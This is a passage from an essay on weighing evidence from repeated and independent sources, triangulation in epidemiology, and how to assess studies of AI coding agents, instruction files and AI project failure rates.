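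| "Yes" twice from the same source | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.232 | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032 | 7.25 |

Two "yes" answers from the same source are more convincing here than one "yes" from each of two sources. A source that answers at random would say "yes" twice only 4% of the time, so the repeated answer is evidence that the source is reliable. A second source might also answer at random, and the first source's answer is no evidence against that.

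This reversal happens only if the source is more likely unreliable than reliable and an unreliable source answers "yes" less than half the time. Vendors' success stories rarely meet the second condition. Suppose each vendor has a 50% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable vendor claims success 90% of the time. One claim then has a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. A second claim from the same vendor raises it to only about 2.2, while a claim from a separate vendor raises it to about 4.5.

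François Claveau objected in 2013 that unreliable sources are often biased rather than random. A badly calibrated thermometer, for example, gives the same wrong reading each time. If the unreliable source in the table always repeated its first answer, a second "yes" from it would leave the ratio at 2.25, compared with 5.1 for two separate sources, so varied evidence would again be stronger. But Claveau also found that when sources are only partly independent, more independence does not always mean stronger support. In 2019 he and Olivier Grenier found further exceptions.

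Barbara Osimani and Jürgen Landes later used a model in which reliable sources sometimes make random errors and biased sources are not completely consistent. The thesis still had exceptions, but fewer, and it held in most realistic cases. They also criticised the original model because, in it, a long series of identical reports from one instrument never begins to look too good to be true.

These models help show when repeating a test of an agent is useful. Running the same benchmark again is a good way to find out whether a high score was luck, since the agent may do worse the second time. But researchers need a different method, such as asking maintainers to review the code, to detect whether the benchmark's tests accept bad work.

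### Triangulation

Epidemiologists turned this idea into a practical method called triangulation. In *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (2016), Deborah Lawlor, Kate Tilling and George Davey Smith define it as combining results from approaches whose main sources of bias are unrelated. They ask researchers to check that all the approaches address the same causal question, account for the timing and length of exposure, and state the likely direction of each approach's bias. Agreement is most convincing when the biases would have pushed the results in opposite directions.

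Research on breastfeeding shows how comparing different settings can help separate an effect from other explanations. In Britain, better-off mothers are more likely to breastfeed, so their children might do better for other reasons. Marie-Jo Brion and colleagues (2011) compared British children with children in Pelotas, a Brazilian city where breastfeeding had little connection with family income. Breastfed children in Britain had lower blood pressure, lower body mass index and higher IQ scores, but only the difference in IQ was also clear in Brazil. A randomised trial in Belarus that encouraged mothers to breastfeed likewise found higher IQ scores, but no clear benefit for weight or blood pressure. Researchers could not have distinguished the effect on IQ from the other two associations using the British data alone.

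Suppose two methods have opposite biases. The first tends to exaggerate benefits, finding one in 90% of cases where it exists and 60% where it doesn't. The second tends to miss benefits, finding one in 50% of cases where it exists and 10% where it doesn't. The first method is therefore 1.5 times as likely to find a benefit when it exists as when it doesn't, and the second is 5 times as likely. If their errors are otherwise unrelated, both methods are 7.5 times as likely to find a benefit when it exists as when it doesn't, and most of that evidence comes from the second method.

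METR's research on AI tools comes close to providing two estimates with opposite biases. Its second trial probably understated the benefit, because programmers held back some tasks, while its 2026 survey relied on self-reports, which had overstated the benefit in the past. The returning programmers in the trial were about 1.2 times as fast with AI, while the median survey respondent reported being 3 times as fast. If both biases ran in the expected directions and the studies measured the same thing, the true speedup would lie between those figures.

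The studies covered different people and periods, and the trial's result was very uncertain, so this comparison is only a rough guide. It is still more informative than a second survey with the same bias.

### How many witnesses on instruction files?

Many sources discuss whether instruction files help coding agents, but they don't all address the same claim. One claim is that an instruction file helps an agent solve more problems in an ordinary, well-documented project.

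| Source | What it shares with other sources | Evidence on this claim |
|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Claude Code and Codex; Python; automated tests | Direct: no significant gain |
| Khatri | Claude Code and Codex; Python; automated tests | Direct, but from only 17 tasks |
| Lulla and colleagues | Codex; projects' own files | Almost none: they measured time and tokens, not correctness |
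| Vercel | Automated tests | Almost none: it tested features the models had not seen |
| Agent developers' advice to use a file | An interest in promoting their agents | Little: they might give it either way |
| More than 60,000 projects with a file | Many may simply follow that advice | Little: having a file doesn't show that it helps |

That leaves two sources, Gloaguen et al. and Khatri. They ran separate experiments, but both relied on automated tests, so both would miss any benefit that such tests don't measure.

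The two studies also carry very different weight. By a rough calculation from the p-value Gloaguen and colleagues give, their result for projects' own files is over 1,000 times as probable if the files have no effect as if they add 10 percentage points to the success rate. Khatri's experiment was too small to add much to that. But Gloaguen and colleagues' result is only about 1.1 times as probable with no effect as with a gain of 5 points, so a modest gain is still possible.

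Vercel's post provides direct evidence that a file is useful when it contains information the agent can't get elsewhere, and so does the test in which Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the other documentation. Vercel had an interest in its result, but Gloaguen and colleagues did not sell the framework and used different tasks. Their agreement therefore strengthens the evidence, although one source is a company blog and the other is an unreviewed preprint.

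Another benchmark of Python problems would probably add less to the debate than a study with a different weakness. For example, researchers could use company records to compare how often programmers had to correct an agent before and after a project introduced a file. Those records could include corrections that benchmarks miss, but they might exaggerate the file's benefit, because teams may start using agents more carefully when they add one. If teams with a file also made fewer corrections in a randomised comparison, more careful use would no longer explain the difference.

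### When sources disagree

Before weighing conflicting reports, a reader should check that they are about the same claim. *The Six Sigma Agent* describes the 95% failure figure as aligned with findings that 26% of AI initiatives get beyond the pilot phase and 48% of AI projects reach production. Those findings imply failure rates of 74% and 52%, which would contradict the 95% figure if all three measured the same thing.

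| Figure | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Organisations that successfully implemented a task-specific tool | Challapally and colleagues |
| 12% | AI pilots that reached production, in a 2023 study by the consulting firm Capgemini | Fortune |
| 26% | AI initiatives that got beyond the pilot phase, in a 2024 analysis by the publisher O'Reilly | *The Six Sigma Agent* |
| 48% | AI projects that reached production, in a survey by Gartner | *The Six Sigma Agent* |

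*Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase* (2026) cites a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey in which 39% of organisations reported any effect of AI on company-wide earnings. This result is compatible with a high failure rate for pilots, because a company can truthfully report an effect on earnings if one of its ten pilots is profitable and the other nine fail.

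Sources can also disagree because they studied different tasks, as Anthropic and Cognition largely did in their dispute over multi-agent systems, or because the models changed between studies. Even when sources address the same claim, they can disagree by chance, since two small, well-run experiments can easily give different results.

If the disagreement remains, the multiplication rule still applies. In the example at the start of this section, a source reports a true claim with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.4. If a fourth independent source of the same quality investigates the claim and does not report it, the ratio for that outcome is 0.2 / 0.6, or one third. The reader's confidence falls from 77% to 53%, a correction that someone who collected only the three favourable reports would miss.

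One good study can outweigh several weak sources, so counting the sources on each side is not enough. Suppose two blog posts each report a result that is twice as probable if a claim is true as if it is false, and a careful experiment produces a result that is five times as probable if the claim is false. The combined likelihood ratio is 2 × 2 × 1/5 = 0.8, so a reader who gave the claim a 30% chance beforehand should now give it about 26%, even though two of the three sources support it.
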